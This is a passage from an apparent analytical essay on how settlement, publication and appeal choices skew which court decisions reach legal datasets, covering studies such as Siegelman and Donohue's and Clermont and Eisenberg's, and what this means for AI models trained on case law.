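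Juries found 82% of the defendants guilty in one group and 37% in the other, but published accounts conflict about which group settled and which went to trial. Klerman and Lee give 82% as the figure for litigated cases, but later in their essay they list the study among those in which plaintiffs won few trials. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) and a companion paper also describe the strong cases as more likely to settle. Klerman and Lee therefore probably swapped the two figures, and guilty defendants were probably more likely to settle. Either way, the gap is far too large for the tried cases to have been a random sample.

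If strong cases did settle, the pattern matches that of the malpractice claims and may have the same two causes. The accused knew better than anyone whether he was guilty, and he had more at stake than the victim because the usual punishment was a fine that went to the state. Klerman found the results consistent with both Priest and Klein's model and the private-information models of Hylton and Shavell.

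The comparison works only while the parties do not expect a verdict after they settle. Once they know that a settlement will not prevent a verdict, an accused person has less reason to pay for one, and a victim who hoped for money has less reason to prosecute. *Settlement and the Decline of Private Prosecution in Thirteenth-Century England* (2011) reports that changes in the treatment of settled cases can explain how often people brought private prosecutions.

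### New York settlements and tax trials

The main evidence against selection comes from New York City. Since 1957, courts there have required most lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to file a confidential "closing statement" when a case ends, giving the amount of any settlement or judgment. Helland and colleagues obtained the 2004 to 2013 statements for Manhattan and the Bronx, which cover 292,689 claims, mainly for injury, death or damage to property.

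Settlements averaged $89,168, and judgments averaged $92,534, including the 71% in which the plaintiff won nothing. Settlements and awards also had similar distributions after Helland and colleagues multiplied each award by 29%, the plaintiffs' overall win rate, to get its expected value before trial. This assumes that plaintiffs with large and small injuries were equally likely to win. The difference between the distributions is still statistically significant, mainly because settlements cluster at round numbers such as $25,000.

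The average judgment and the average settlement may be close partly by luck. Judgments varied so widely that the average of 3,849 of them is uncertain by roughly $20,000 in either direction. A few enormous settlements also affect the settlement average, and the gap between the two averages depends on how many of the largest cases are left out.

In a simple model by Helland and colleagues, large and small claims are equally likely to go to trial. Both sides know the plaintiff's chance of winning but misjudge the damages by some percentage, and their trial costs are proportional to their estimates. Suppose the chance is 50%, each side expects a trial to cost it a tenth of the damages it estimates, the plaintiff overestimates the damages by 30%, and the defendant underestimates them by 30%. For a claim truly worth $100,000, the plaintiff wants at least $52,000 to settle and the defendant will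 pay at most $42,000, so they go to trial. For a claim worth $1 million, both figures are ten times as high, and they still go to trial.

This model gives every plaintiff the same chance of winning, so it does not address whether the tried cases were weaker. The New York data don't show this either, because a settlement reflects both how likely the plaintiff was to win and how much she would have won, and nobody reviewed the files to separate the two. Suppose that the settled plaintiffs had a 60% chance of winning $150,000 and the tried ones a 30% chance of winning $300,000. Both groups of claims would be worth $90,000 on average, even though the settled claims were twice as likely to succeed. These figures are invented, but those for the tried plaintiffs are close to the real ones, who won 29% of the time and received an average of $315,187 when they did.

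Other studies provide some evidence for each half of this pattern. The malpractice study found weaker claims among the tried cases. *Which Cases Go to Trial* (Lederman 1999) found that in the US Tax Court, where taxpayers challenge the government's assessments, cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial. This agrees with the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, since the cost of a trial is usually a smaller fraction of a larger claim. If both tendencies were present in New York, they could have cancelled each other out.

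They did not cancel in the malpractice sample. The average payment out of court there was $462,099, while the average verdict, counting cases the patients lost as zero, was only about $167,000, so the New York result does not hold for injury claims in general. Helland and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data which model of litigation is correct, and prefer the one without selection because it is the simplest. The New York figures are weak evidence for or against selection in the kinds of conduct that appear in court decisions.

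Tried and settled cases can also differ in what affects the result. Lederman and Hrung's *Do Attorneys Do Their Clients Justice?* (2006) found that taxpayers with a lawyer got significantly better financial results in tried Tax Court cases, but found no such effect in settled ones. Someone who studied only tried cases would overestimate how much a lawyer helps the average taxpayer.

### Traces of selection in win rates

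Most researchers have no information about settled cases, so they look for signs of selection in the cases that courts decided. Many have checked whether plaintiffs win half of all trials, and nearly all found that plaintiffs don't. Klerman and Lee point out that this is a poor test, because real litigation is far from the conditions under which Priest and Klein predicted 50%.

In 1995 Waldfogel tried a better test, comparing trial rates with win rates in US federal cases. In groups where only around 10% of cases went to trial, plaintiffs won close to half of the trials. Where trials were common, win rates were often far from 50%. Honest error should produce this pattern, while private information should produce the opposite.

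Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, looked for the same pattern in Taiwan, where settlement is much less common. They grouped 476,709 civil cases by court, procedure and subject. When debt cases were excluded, a settlement rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with a win rate about 1 point closer to 50%. The effect is small, and it disappeared in cases worth more than $75,000. It is still informative because Taiwan has no American-style discovery, so private information should last longer there and push win rates away from 50%.

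Neither study shows that the tried cases were close. Gelbach's objection, that flexible versions of the models can produce almost any combination of settlement and win rates, applies to both. The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to settlement.

In 1996 Kessler, Meites and Miller asked what explains departures from a 50% win rate for plaintiffs. They compared many types of case and found that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8 percent lower where defendants had more at stake, a result of borderline statistical significance. Klerman and Lee report that most of the other factors in the study, including private information and disputes about the amount of damages, had significant explanatory power. Selection probably has several causes, whose relative importance varies by type of case.

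### How many cases settle

Klerman and Lee estimate that about two thirds of cases settle in the United States, and often 20% or fewer elsewhere. Lawyers often say that 95% or even 99% settle, but those figures include every case that a judge dismissed or a plaintiff abandoned.

Even careful American estimates of settlement rates are uncertain. Eisenberg and Lanvers, whose work Helland and colleagues review, found rates of 57.7% and 71.6% in two federal districts. The court records marked only about 22% of cases as settled, so Eisenberg and Lanvers inferred the rest from voluntary dismissals. Their rates are probably too high, because in some of those dismissals the plaintiff must have given up without settling.

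Rates also vary widely by type of claim. The 95% figure may come from Ross's 1962 study of car insurance claims, in which only 4% of claims went to trial. But another 32% ended with no trial and no payment to the claimant. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (Wong, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) found that fewer than a quarter of these malpractice claims settled. The table compares these figures with those from New York, Japan and Taiwan.

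| Claims | Reported by | Settled | Dropped, withdrawn or dismissed | Judgment or other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City injury claims | Helland and colleagues | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| US car insurance claims | Ross | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| US emergency and urgent care malpractice claims | Wong and colleagues | 23% | 66% | 11% |
| Japanese malpractice claims | *Characteristics and trends* | 53% | 5% | 42% |
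| Taiwanese civil cases | Chang and Hubbard | 24% | Counted as settled | 76% |

The categories do not match exactly. For example, the Taiwanese figures cover only lawsuits, while the New York figures include claims that ended before anyone sued. Still, both sets of figures show that settlement is not the only way cases end before a court decides them. Helland and colleagues think the cases plaintiffs abandoned were mostly very weak or brought only as a nuisance. If defendants settle the strongest claims and plaintiffs drop the weakest, courts see too few clear cases of either kind.

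Where settlement is rare, court decisions may include far more examples of routine conduct. In Taiwan, about 70% of cases over borrowed money end in a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant doesn't respond or appear. Only about 17% of other cases end this way. Training a model on all Taiwanese judgments would give it many examples of people who plainly owed a debt, while training it on American trials would give it very few. The defaults would teach it little about how courts weigh evidence, however, because nobody contested the claims.

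### Injuries that never become claims

Even a complete set of insurers' files would leave out grievances that never became claims, which made up more than a quarter of the grievances in Miller and Sarat's survey. In a count based on the New York closing statements, about 548 of every 1,000 claims taken on by a lawyer led to a lawsuit, 13 to a decision by a court and 4 to an award for the plaintiff. This count leaves out everyone who never hired a lawyer.

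Neither count includes people who did not realise that someone had wronged them. In medicine, researchers can look for these people in hospital records. *Review of Medical Malpractice Issues in Malaysia under Tort Litigation System* cites a 1977 California study in which negligence injured patients in 0.79% of hospital admissions. Studdert and colleagues cite later research showing that the great majority of patients injured by negligence do not sue. Their own sample therefore can't show how often doctors make mistakes, even though it includes settled claims.

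Whether someone files a claim depends on more than the injury. Helland and colleagues found the most claims per person in poorer areas of New York, such as Harlem and the Bronx. Residents there may suffer more injuries, or a few thousand dollars may matter more to them. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1996) assumes that individuals differ more than companies in how costly they find it to sue. If so, the plaintiff's identity helps predict both whether a case goes to trial and who wins.

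Chang and Hubbard found that Taiwanese plaintiffs won most of their small cases at first instance, and that their win rate fell towards 50% as the stakes rose. One explanation, which they credit to Klerman, is that a small claim is worth the cost of a lawsuit only if the plaintiff is very likely to win, while a large claim may be worth bringing at lower odds. If so, the small disputes that reach court would be more one-sided than small disputes in general.

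The economy can also change the mix of cases. Siegelman and Donohue argued in 1995 that dismissed workers are more likely to sue during a recession, because they can't easily find another job, and that the additional claims are weaker on average. They found that plaintiffs in employment discrimination cases won a smaller share of trials in recessions. Klerman and Lee treat this as evidence against the no-inferences hypothesis, since settlement had not removed all trace of the weaker claims. A fall in the win rate therefore need not reflect a change in the law or in employers' behavior.

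### Settling to avoid a precedent

Some litigants consider future cases when deciding whether to settle. In his 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Marc Galanter distinguished people who rarely go to court from "repeat players", such as insurers, who go often. A repeat player cares about the rule a case produces as well as the money. Galanter argued that it would settle where it expected an unfavourable rule and fight where it expected a favourable one.

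Suppose an insurer faces a $50,000 claim that depends on an unresolved point of law, and it has 500 similar claims waiting. If a ruling for this claimant would add $2,000 to the cost of each of the others, losing would cost the insurer $1,050,000. Even with a 10% chance of losing, and ignoring trial costs, the insurer would do better to pay the claimant up to $105,000 than to risk a ruling. The claimant, who could win only $50,000 at trial, would be glad to accept. The insurer can then wait for a claimant with less sympathetic facts and take that case to judgment.

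If repeat players often settle cases that could set a precedent against them, published decisions will favour the rules they want and include few of the cases that might have gone the other way. The strategy has limits, because a reputation for generous settlements attracts more claims, and an advocacy group that wants a precedent may refuse to settle.

The evidence is mostly indirect. Chang and Hubbard found that corporations won more often than individuals in Taiwan, as Galanter's theory would predict, but corporations may also have better records or bring stronger claims. Kessler and colleagues' borderline result, that plaintiffs win less when defendants have more at stake, also fits the theory, but defendants can have more at stake for reasons other than precedent, such as reputation. Neither result shows that anyone settled to prevent a ruling, and confidential settlements seldom record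 why the parties settled.

### When a new rule changes who sues

The same problem arises in measuring the effect of a legal change. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court made it harder for a complaint to survive a motion to dismiss by requiring it to allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. Comparing the share of motions granted before and after the decisions may not isolate their effect, because plaintiffs can respond by changing which complaints they file, and defendants by changing which ones they challenge.

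An invented example shows how this could hide a large effect. Under the old rule, plaintiffs file 1,000 suits, defendants move to dismiss 200 of them, and judges grant 100 of the motions. Under the new rule, judges would grant 150 of the same 200 motions, but 80 of those 150 plaintiffs decide not to sue. Defendants also move to dismiss 60 suits that they would not have challenged under the old rule, and judges grant 20 of those motions.

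| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suits filed | 1,000 | 920 |
| Motions to dismiss | 200 | 180 |
| Motions granted | 100 | 90 |
| Share of motions granted | 50% | 50% |
| Claims dismissed or never filed because of the rule | 100 | 170 |

The new rule stops 70% more claims, yet the share of successful motions is the same and the number of dismissals has fallen. Different reactions by the parties could produce the opposite result. As Helland and colleagues note, Gelbach showed in 2012 that when pleading standards change, the number of motions may rise or fall, and so may the share that judges grant. Klerman and Lee cite the research on *Twombly* and *Iqbal* as a notable case in which selection effects became a significant part of the debate.

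One partial remedy is to look only at suits already filed when the rule changed. Those plaintiffs, like the thirteenth-century litigants whose settlements the judges ignored, had made their choice without knowing what was coming. But defendants could still read the new decision before deciding whether to file a motion, and either side could still offer to settle.

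## Published and unpublished decisions compared

Even when a case is litigated to a decision, that decision may never reach a reader. The judge may rule without writing anything, or may write an opinion that has no force as precedent or that no database holds. Judges do much of the selecting after a ruling, and their reasons differ from those of the parties, who do most of it before.

### What "unpublished" means

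In the US federal appeals courts, "unpublished" means only that an opinion is non-precedential. It may still be available online, and lawyers may cite any unpublished opinion that a federal court has issued since 2007. An unwritten decision is one that a judge announces aloud, without written reasons. An unavailable decision has written reasons, but only in a court file that no database has copied.

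| Type of decision | Written reasons | Binds later judges | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published appeals opinion | Yes | Yes, within that court's region | Printed reports and databases |
| Unpublished appeals opinion | Usually, often short | No | Databases, with gaps |
| Trial judge's written opinion | Yes | No | Databases, if someone submits or collects it |
| Trial judge's spoken ruling | No | No | The court's own file, if anywhere |

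Most appeals decisions are unpublished. The share rose from nearly 80% at the start of the century to nearly 90% by the time of *Invisible Adjudication* (2018). It varies a good deal between courts. The Fourth Circuit left 96.3% of its decisions unpublished in the year to September 2016. Commercial databases hold many unpublished opinions, but McAlister found in 2021 that they lack many others.

A federal trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges whether or not it is published, so the important question for trial courts is whether an opinion exists and can be found. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, by Siegelman and Donohue, roughly estimates from 1980s research that of every 100 employment discrimination cases filed in federal court, judges rule on 40 to 60, write a decision in about 35, and submit 12 to 22 for publication. At the time, LEXIS, a large commercial database of US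 law, included nearly everything it received. Since 2002 a federal statute has required courts to post their written opinions online, so more are probably available now, but the statute does not require judges to write opinions.

### Which decisions judges publish

Each federal appeals court has guidelines for choosing which opinions to publish. Varsava (2024), in *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status*, calls them vague because they rely on subjective words such as "importance" and "significance" and leave judges and their staff wide discretion. Even judges who followed the guidelines faithfully would leave routine cases unpublished, since a decision that applies a familiar rule to ordinary facts is rarely important in this sense.

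It is less clear how far judges follow such guidelines. *Decision Making*, a review of research on judges, cites a 2004 finding by Swenson that federal trial judges were more likely to publish when a case met the official criteria. But Taha compared 55 published decisions with 133 unpublished ones in 2001 and found that publication also depended on the judge. Older judges, those with a political background and those with higher ratings from the American Bar Association published more, while judges with heavier caseloads published less. Olson interviewed lawyers after their federal cases in Minnesota had ended and found no relationship between whether they thought a case raised broader legal issues and whether it produced an opinion on a database.

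Publication rates also depend on who appeals. *Is Unpublished Unequal* (2022) found that between 2008 and 2018, people who appealed without a lawyer were one-twelfth as likely to receive a published opinion as people who had one. Prisoners and immigrants also had publication rates well below the average, while cases started by the US government had a rate well above it. Some of the gap may be justified, because people without lawyers may raise weak points or fail to raise good ones. Either way, a learner who relies on published opinions will see relatively little about how the law treats a prisoner who complains about his medical care, and relatively more about the disputes the government chose to bring.

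Varsava studied federal appeals opinions from 2005 to 2017 and found that, with other factors held constant, opinions by men were more likely to be published than opinions by women, and opinions by white judges more likely than opinions by Black judges. These gaps show that legal importance alone does not determine what becomes a precedent, but they would distort the content of the law only if these groups of judges tend to decide cases or explain their decisions differently.

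Publication also depends on the kind of ruling, which may be the most serious problem for anyone who wants to learn what the law forbids. Siegelman and Donohue cite studies by Franklin, who found that trial judges were more likely to publish when they ended a case, by dismissing it or granting summary judgment, than when they refused to do so. The losing side may appeal a ruling that ends the case, so the judge has to justify it, whereas a refusal only sends the parties on towards trial or settlement. Rulings that end a case early mostly favour defendants, while refusals favour plaintiffs, so a reader would see many explanations of why conduct was lawful and few of why it might not have been.

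### Employment cases with and without an opinion

Siegelman and Donohue made the best-known direct comparison. They began with a list of all 4,310 employment discrimination cases filed in the federal court for the Chicago area between July 1972 and December 1986. They searched LEXIS for each case's docket number and found an opinion for 867 of the cases, or 20%. They call these cases "published", which here means only that LEXIS had an opinion. They then drew random samples of the published and unpublished cases and read the original court files.

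| | No opinion on LEXIS | Opinion on LEXIS |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the sample | 105 | 114 |
| Average thickness of the court file | 2.0 inches | 5.2 inches |
| Class action certified | 1.9% | 13.1% |
| Claim of unlawful firing | 75.2% | 62.3% |
| Claim of race discrimination | 63.8% | 48.2% |
| Settled | 68% | 35% |
| Plaintiff's share of wins in cases that did not settle | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| One side appealed | 1.9% | 20.1% |

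In a class action, one or more plaintiffs sue on behalf of a larger group. The cases with an opinion were also larger and more complicated in other ways. Managers, professionals and technical workers brought more of them, and machine operators brought fewer. Where the court files recorded an award, it averaged $47,907 per plaintiff in cases with an opinion and $12,375 in cases without one, although each average comes from fewer than twenty cases.

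The mix of legal claims differed most. Among the cases without an opinion, seven plaintiffs relied on the Equal Pay Act, an old statute whose meaning was largely settled, and six on the newer Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Among the cases with an opinion, one relied on the Equal Pay Act and 28 on the age statute. Judges had little left to explain about the Equal Pay Act and so seldom wrote opinions on it, which might lead someone who read only the opinions to think that hardly anyone still complained of unequal pay.

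The outcomes are easier to interpret if one applies the two samples to 1,000 filed cases, of which 200 have an opinion.

| Outcome | All 1,000 cases | The 200 with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 613 | 70 |
| Defendant won | 334 | 109 |
| Plaintiff won at trial | 24 | 16 |
| Other | 29 | 5 |

A reader of the opinions would find two thirds of the plaintiffs' victories, one third of the defendants' and about one ninth of the settled cases. The plaintiffs' win rate would appear to be 13%, but was about 7%. The reader would also think that far fewer plaintiffs settled than really did, although most plaintiffs who got anything got it by settling.

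The estimate for plaintiffs' victories is unreliable because it depends on a single win in the sample without opinions, and the difference in win rates is not statistically significant. Some of the cases in the "settled" row may be ones that the plaintiff simply dropped. But the difference in settlement rates is too large to be due to sampling error. Siegelman and Donohue argue, much as Priest and Klein would, that complicated and novel cases settle less often because they are more uncertain. Judges therefore have more of these cases to write about, and more to say about each.

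These figures come from one court and one period. Within that period, the share of cases with an opinion on LEXIS rose from 6% of those filed in 1974 to 27% of those filed in 1986. Siegelman and Donohue suspected that the share rose because the law had become more complicated, but they could not rule out other causes. An AI model that learned from these opinions how common employment disputes were each year would treat a change in record-keeping or in judges' habits as a change in the workplace.

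Location had a similar effect. Siegelman and Donohue searched LEXIS for opinions in samples of employment discrimination cases from seven districts. They found opinions for 30.1% of the cases from Manhattan's federal court, but only about 5.5% of those from Atlanta and New Orleans. Courts that produced many opinions in these cases also tended to do so in other civil cases. The Manhattan court accounted for 22% of all civil cases that ended in the seven districts, but about 39% of the opinions.

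### When the missing cases change a finding

Siegelman and Donohue give a condition for when opinions are a fair sample of cases. Let X be whatever the researcher wants to measure and Z the event that a case has an opinion. The average of X among cases with an opinion is correct only if E(X | Z) = E(X), which means that knowing a case has an opinion does not change the expected value of X. If women's cases are as likely as men's to produce opinions, the opinions give the right proportion of women among plaintiffs, even if cases with opinions take much longer than cases overall.

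Several published findings did not hold when checked against samples that included cases without opinions. Burstein concluded from federal appeals decisions that women often act collectively against discrimination and win more than half of their cases. Siegelman and Donohue checked this against a sample of 1,106 employment discrimination cases from across the country, with and without opinions. Only 58 of the 356 sex discrimination cases had more than one plaintiff, and employment discrimination plaintiffs in general won closer to 20% of their cases than 50%. Burstein's figures reasonably described appeals, which tend to be large and hard-fought cases, but not how women usually respond to discrimination.

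A study by Feild and Holley is closer to what a machine-learning model does. They took 66 employment discrimination cases with written opinions and looked for features of the employer's staff appraisals that predicted who won. Five features did, including whether the employer gave its assessors written instructions. This estimate of fact weights is vulnerable to the problem in the earlier example of the 200 dismissed workers. If employers without written instructions usually settle, the few who reach a judgment probably have some other strong point in their favour, and the instructions will seem to matter less than they do. Siegelman and Donohue object that the statistical method assumes publication is unrelated to who wins, which the theory gives strong reason to doubt, but they do not show that Feild and Holley's result was wrong.

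A search can return many opinions on the right statute but few about the conduct being studied. Leonard had used LEXIS to count class actions over race and sex discrimination, in order to test whether lawsuits led companies to hire more Black workers. Siegelman and Donohue tried to repeat his search and read 304 of the 1,815 opinions it returned. Of the 257 they could classify, 67 were duplicates, were not class actions or had nothing to do with employment discrimination. Among the rest, 130 involved minority workers. Only 25 of those challenged hiring practices alone, while 63 concerned only the treatment of existing employees.

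*Mapping the Iceberg* (2020) returns to the subject three decades later, when researchers can obtain many more court documents electronically. It argues that published opinions are especially poor sources for studying trial courts because a case there passes through many stages. An employer might lose a motion to dismiss, win part of a motion for summary judgment and settle the rest. If only the summary judgment ruling produced an opinion, a database of opinions would record the case as a partial victory for the employer, whereas the docket, the court's log of every step, would show all three events. A researcher studying how judges treat such claims could get different answers from the two sources without making a mistake in either.

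### How family leave looks in the reports

The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 lets many US employees take up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave to care for a new baby or a sick relative, or because they are seriously ill themselves, and forbids employers to punish them for taking it. Albiston's *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999) analyses the early court opinions on the statute and describes a "paradox of losing by winning". An employee who gets her job back in a settlement has won her dispute, but her case then drops out of the material judges use to interpret the statute. The employees who remain in that material are mostly those whose employers expected to win.

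An invented example shows how much published and unpublished decisions can differ. Employers dismiss 100 people who took leave to care for a sick parent but never filled in the company's leave form. Of these, 60 can prove they told a manager about the illness, and 40 can't. The employers settle with 55 of the first group and 10 of the second, and ask for summary judgment in the other 35 cases. Judges grant it in 28 and refuse it in 7, and they write opinions more often when they grant it.

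| What happened | Employees | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The employer settled | 65 | 0 |
| The judge refused summary judgment | 7 | 2 |
| The judge granted summary judgment | 28 | 21 |

Employers win 21 of the 23 opinions, or 91%. A reader of these opinions could easily conclude that an employee who skips the form loses her protection. A personnel manager who had handled all 100 disputes would have learned almost the opposite, because 55 of the 60 employees who could prove they told a manager received a settlement, whether or not they had skipped the form.

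Neither of them has the whole truth. Employers sometimes settle to avoid the cost of a lawsuit they would win, so a settlement does not prove that the employee was entitled to anything. The 21 rulings may also all be correct, since most of the employees who lost had no proof that they told anyone. A careful reader who noticed this might still work out that telling a manager was what mattered. But with only two opinions on the other side, much would depend on how clearly those two judges described the facts, and a statistical model would have very little to learn from.

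Albiston explains how early opinions might also influence later interpretations of the statute. If a judge in a new case finds 21 opinions in which an employee without a form lost, and two in which she did not, the employer's position looks stronger than before, and the employer may make a lower settlement offer next time. This can happen without any employer planning it, although an employer with many similar disputes has a reason to plan it. Albiston's later book, *Institutional Inequality and the Mobilization of the Family and Medical Leave Act*, also discusses the cases most likely to lead to generous readings of leave rights and how far the law can change what people expect at work.

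Some published decisions on family leave have favored employees. In *Manuel v. Westlake Polymers* (1995), one of the cases Albiston cites, a federal appeals court held that an employee who asks for leave need not mention the statute by name. Employees have also been nearly twice as likely to win when they sue under the leave statute as under Title VII, the main federal statute against employment discrimination. Selection can therefore make a right look weaker than it is in practice without making it look worthless.

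If one counts a settlement as at least a partial success, 69% of plaintiffs in cases without an opinion succeeded in Siegelman and Donohue's sample, compared with 43% in cases with one. Their results seem to contradict Albiston's argument only when settlements are excluded, because the remaining plaintiffs did better in cases with an opinion. Both studies are consistent with a system in which most employees who get something do so in cases that produce no opinion.

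### What the machine-readable collections contain

Researchers who train AI models on case law usually use large collections that others have assembled. Each collection has gaps that depend on where its documents came from.

Harvard Law School's Caselaw Access Project scanned the printed volumes of US court reports and holds more than six million decisions, dating back to the colonial period. It doesn't include rulings that were never printed. CourtListener, which the non-profit Free Law Project runs, includes many non-precedential opinions because it also collects from courts' websites. It has dockets and other filings too, many of which users bought from the federal courts' paid records system and shared. These can show that a case settled, which an opinion usually can't. Coverage of dockets and filings is probably better for cases that someone wanted to follow.

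*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of about 256 gigabytes of English-language text from 35 sources, for training language models. The collection contains court opinions and filings, statutes, regulations, contracts, casebooks and government agency publications. The contracts may fill some of the gaps in case law, since most contracts never lead to a dispute, although those in a public collection may not be typical.

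Every source in the Pile of Law has also been filtered by some legal system's privacy rules. US courts seal some cases, the Justice Department keeps immigration applications out of public view, and applications for Social Security disability benefits are also kept private. Both kinds of application are among the most common ways ordinary people encounter the law, and they are missing for reasons unrelated to how close or important the cases were. Other countries have different rules. German courts remove all identifying details from their judgments, and Canada lets people have most criminal records sealed after a period of good behaviour.

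Privacy rules can also change, which changes the set of published cases. According to Henderson and colleagues, the names and details of most Chinese criminal cases were public as of 2016, but since 2021 Chinese courts have put far fewer judgments online and have removed many older ones. Two models trained a few years apart on "all available Chinese judgments" could therefore learn from quite different samples, even if the courts had decided every kind of case the same way throughout.

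The main research collection for Britain is the Cambridge Law Corpus. When Östling, Sargeant and colleagues introduced it in *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (2023), it held 258,146 cases from 53 courts, the oldest from the sixteenth century and most from the twentieth and twenty-first. It has since grown to more than 320,000 cases, according to Steffek and Sargeant in *The Cambridge Law Corpus*. The first release left out the courts of Scotland and Northern Ireland, which have their own legal systems, but Steffek and Sargeant say those judgments will follow.

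A legal technology company, CourtCorrect, supplied the original documents, and all of the cases were already public elsewhere. The corpus therefore makes public judgments easier to analyse but adds no unpublished ones. It may lose a few, because the researchers promise to remove a case immediately if anyone asks. People are presumably more likely to ask when a judgment embarrasses them.

When the corpus appeared, the official alternative, the National Archives' public website of judgments, was more limited. It covered only cases decided after 2003, prohibited bulk downloads, and did not allow computational analysis under its standard licence. People could look up individual judgments there, but researchers who wanted to measure which judgments were missing, or train a model on the available ones, had to get the text elsewhere.

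## Appeals and the weight of higher courts

American law students learn mainly from casebooks, which are collections of edited opinions, mostly from appeals. Lawyers cite appellate decisions because, unlike trial judges' opinions, they can bind other judges. Later opinions, lawyers' briefs and treatises quote the important passages, so a language model's training data may contain one sentence from the Supreme Court many times and a trial judge's opinion only once. State trial courts, which receive far more lawsuits than the federal courts, publish hardly any opinions.

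Very few civil cases lead to a ruling on appeal. *Appeals of Civil Trials Concluded in 2005* (Farole and Cohen, 2011) tracked the appeals from an estimated 26,950 US state trials over injuries, contracts and property. In the places that kept full counts, trials made up about 3% of all such cases that ended that year. That implies that of every 1,000 cases, about 4 led to an appeal after trial and fewer than 3 led to a ruling on the substance of that appeal. These figures leave out appeals against dismissals and summary judgments, so state appeals courts ruled on more cases than the figures show. The cases they rule on depend mainly on whether the losing party appeals and, at the highest level, on which appeals the judges choose to hear.

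### Who appeals

A losing party who thinks only about money will appeal if the amount at stake, multiplied by the chance of overturning the judgment, is more than the appeal will cost. If an appeal costs $30,000, a defendant who has to pay $60,000 needs a better than even chance of winning it, while for one who has to pay $1 million, any chance above 3% is enough. Large awards should therefore lead to more appeals, and they do in Farole and Cohen's figures.

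| Award at trial | Trials | Share appealed | Share of appeals rulings that changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,780 | 14% | 26% |
| Less than $100,000 | 11,380 | 10% | 34% |
| $100,000 or more | 4,230 | 29% | 49% |

Parties appealed 44% of awards of $1 million or more. Cases with awards of at least $100,000 made up 16% of the trials but 31% of the appeals and about 45% of the successful appeals.

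The last column shows that people with little at stake succeeded less often on appeal. This does not fit the simple calculation, under which they should appeal only when they have a good chance and so succeed more often. Perhaps bigger cases have better lawyers and longer trials, in which the judge has more opportunities to make a mistake. Appeals judges may also look harder at large awards.

In 39% of the appeals, the court never ruled on the substance, because it dismissed the appeal or a party withdrew it, typically after a settlement. An insurer can therefore still avoid an unfavourable precedent by settling after it loses at trial.

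Winners also appeal sometimes, for example because they think the award is too small. In their study of federal appeals, Clermont and Eisenberg at first assumed that defendants had brought every appeal against a judgment for a plaintiff. They then found that plaintiffs had brought more than a quarter of these appeals, and excluded them. A model that labels every reversal of a judgment for a plaintiff as a victory for the defendant would make the same mistake.

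### Why defendants do better

Losing plaintiffs and losing defendants appeal at similar rates, 12% and 10% in Farole and Cohen's data. An earlier study, the National Center for State Courts' *Civil Trials on Appeal Part 1*, also found similar rates. But defendants are much more likely to succeed. The table gives Clermont and Eisenberg's figures for federal injury and contract cases that ended in fiscal years 1988 to 1997. Reversals here include partial reversals and orders sending the case back to the trial court.

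| Type of trial | Defendants' appeals | Reversed | Plaintiffs' appeals | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal injury, jury | 369 | 31% | 680 | 12% |
| Other, jury | 254 | 31% | 162 | 17% |
| Personal injury, judge | 57 | 28% | 148 | 13% |
| Other, judge | 254 | 22% | 219 | 22% |
| All | 934 | 28% | 1,209 | 15% |

State courts show a similar gap. Eisenberg and Heise (2009), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?*, examined 549 appeals from trials in 46 large counties and found that defendants won reversals in 41.5% of their appeals and plaintiffs in 21.5%.

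Clermont and Eisenberg, in *Plaintiphobia in the Appellate Courts*, attribute the gap to the attitudes of appeals judges, who probably think, wrongly, that trial courts favour plaintiffs. Judges who believed this would intervene most when a jury had sided with an injured person, and least when a trial judge had decided a commercial dispute. The federal figures fit this prediction. The gap is 19 percentage points in the first row of the table and almost zero in the fourth.

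Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and his colleague Linda Elliott rejected this explanation in *Beware of Numbers (and Unsupported Claims of Judicial Bias)*. They suggest that defendants more often raise questions of law, which appeals judges decide afresh. Plaintiffs usually have to prove their case at trial, so when they lose they more often dispute the facts, on which appeals judges defer to the trial court. Clermont and Eisenberg could not rule this out because the federal database recorded who won but not what the parties argued.

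Edwards and Elliott did not test their suggestion either, though they noted that a researcher could by reading the briefs and opinions. They also expected judges' decisions to be easier to overturn than juries' verdicts, because a judge gives reasons that the loser can attack. In Farole and Cohen's data, appeals courts instead changed the result in 40% of their rulings on jury trials and 25% of those on trials before a judge. Clermont and Eisenberg (2002), in *Judge Harry Edwards*, replied that Edwards's argument would undermine much of the empirical research on law, not only theirs.

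Selection offers another explanation that requires no bias in any court. Suppose that 1,000 cases go to trial, plaintiffs deserve to win 300 of them, and trial courts get 10% of cases wrong in each direction. Then 30 plaintiffs and 70 defendants lose when they should have won. Plaintiffs win 340 trials and defendants win 660. If every loser appeals and the appeals court corrects every mistake, defendants succeed in 70 of 340 appeals, or 21%, and plaintiffs in 30 of 660, or 5%. The gap arises only because plaintiffs brought more weak cases than strong ones to trial.

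Eisenberg and Farber (2011), in *Why do Plaintiffs Lose Appeals?*, built a model linking trial results, appeal rates and success on appeal, and estimated it from federal cases. They found evidence for this selection explanation and against the idea that trial courts favour plaintiffs. The result is notable because Eisenberg had helped develop the theory about judges' attitudes.

It does not refute that theory, however. Eisenberg and Farber define the right outcome as one that an appeals court would leave in place. If appeals judges lean towards defendants, some plaintiffs with good cases will count as people who should have lost. Appeals judges could also mistakenly believe that trial courts are unfair, even if the evidence shows that they are fair.

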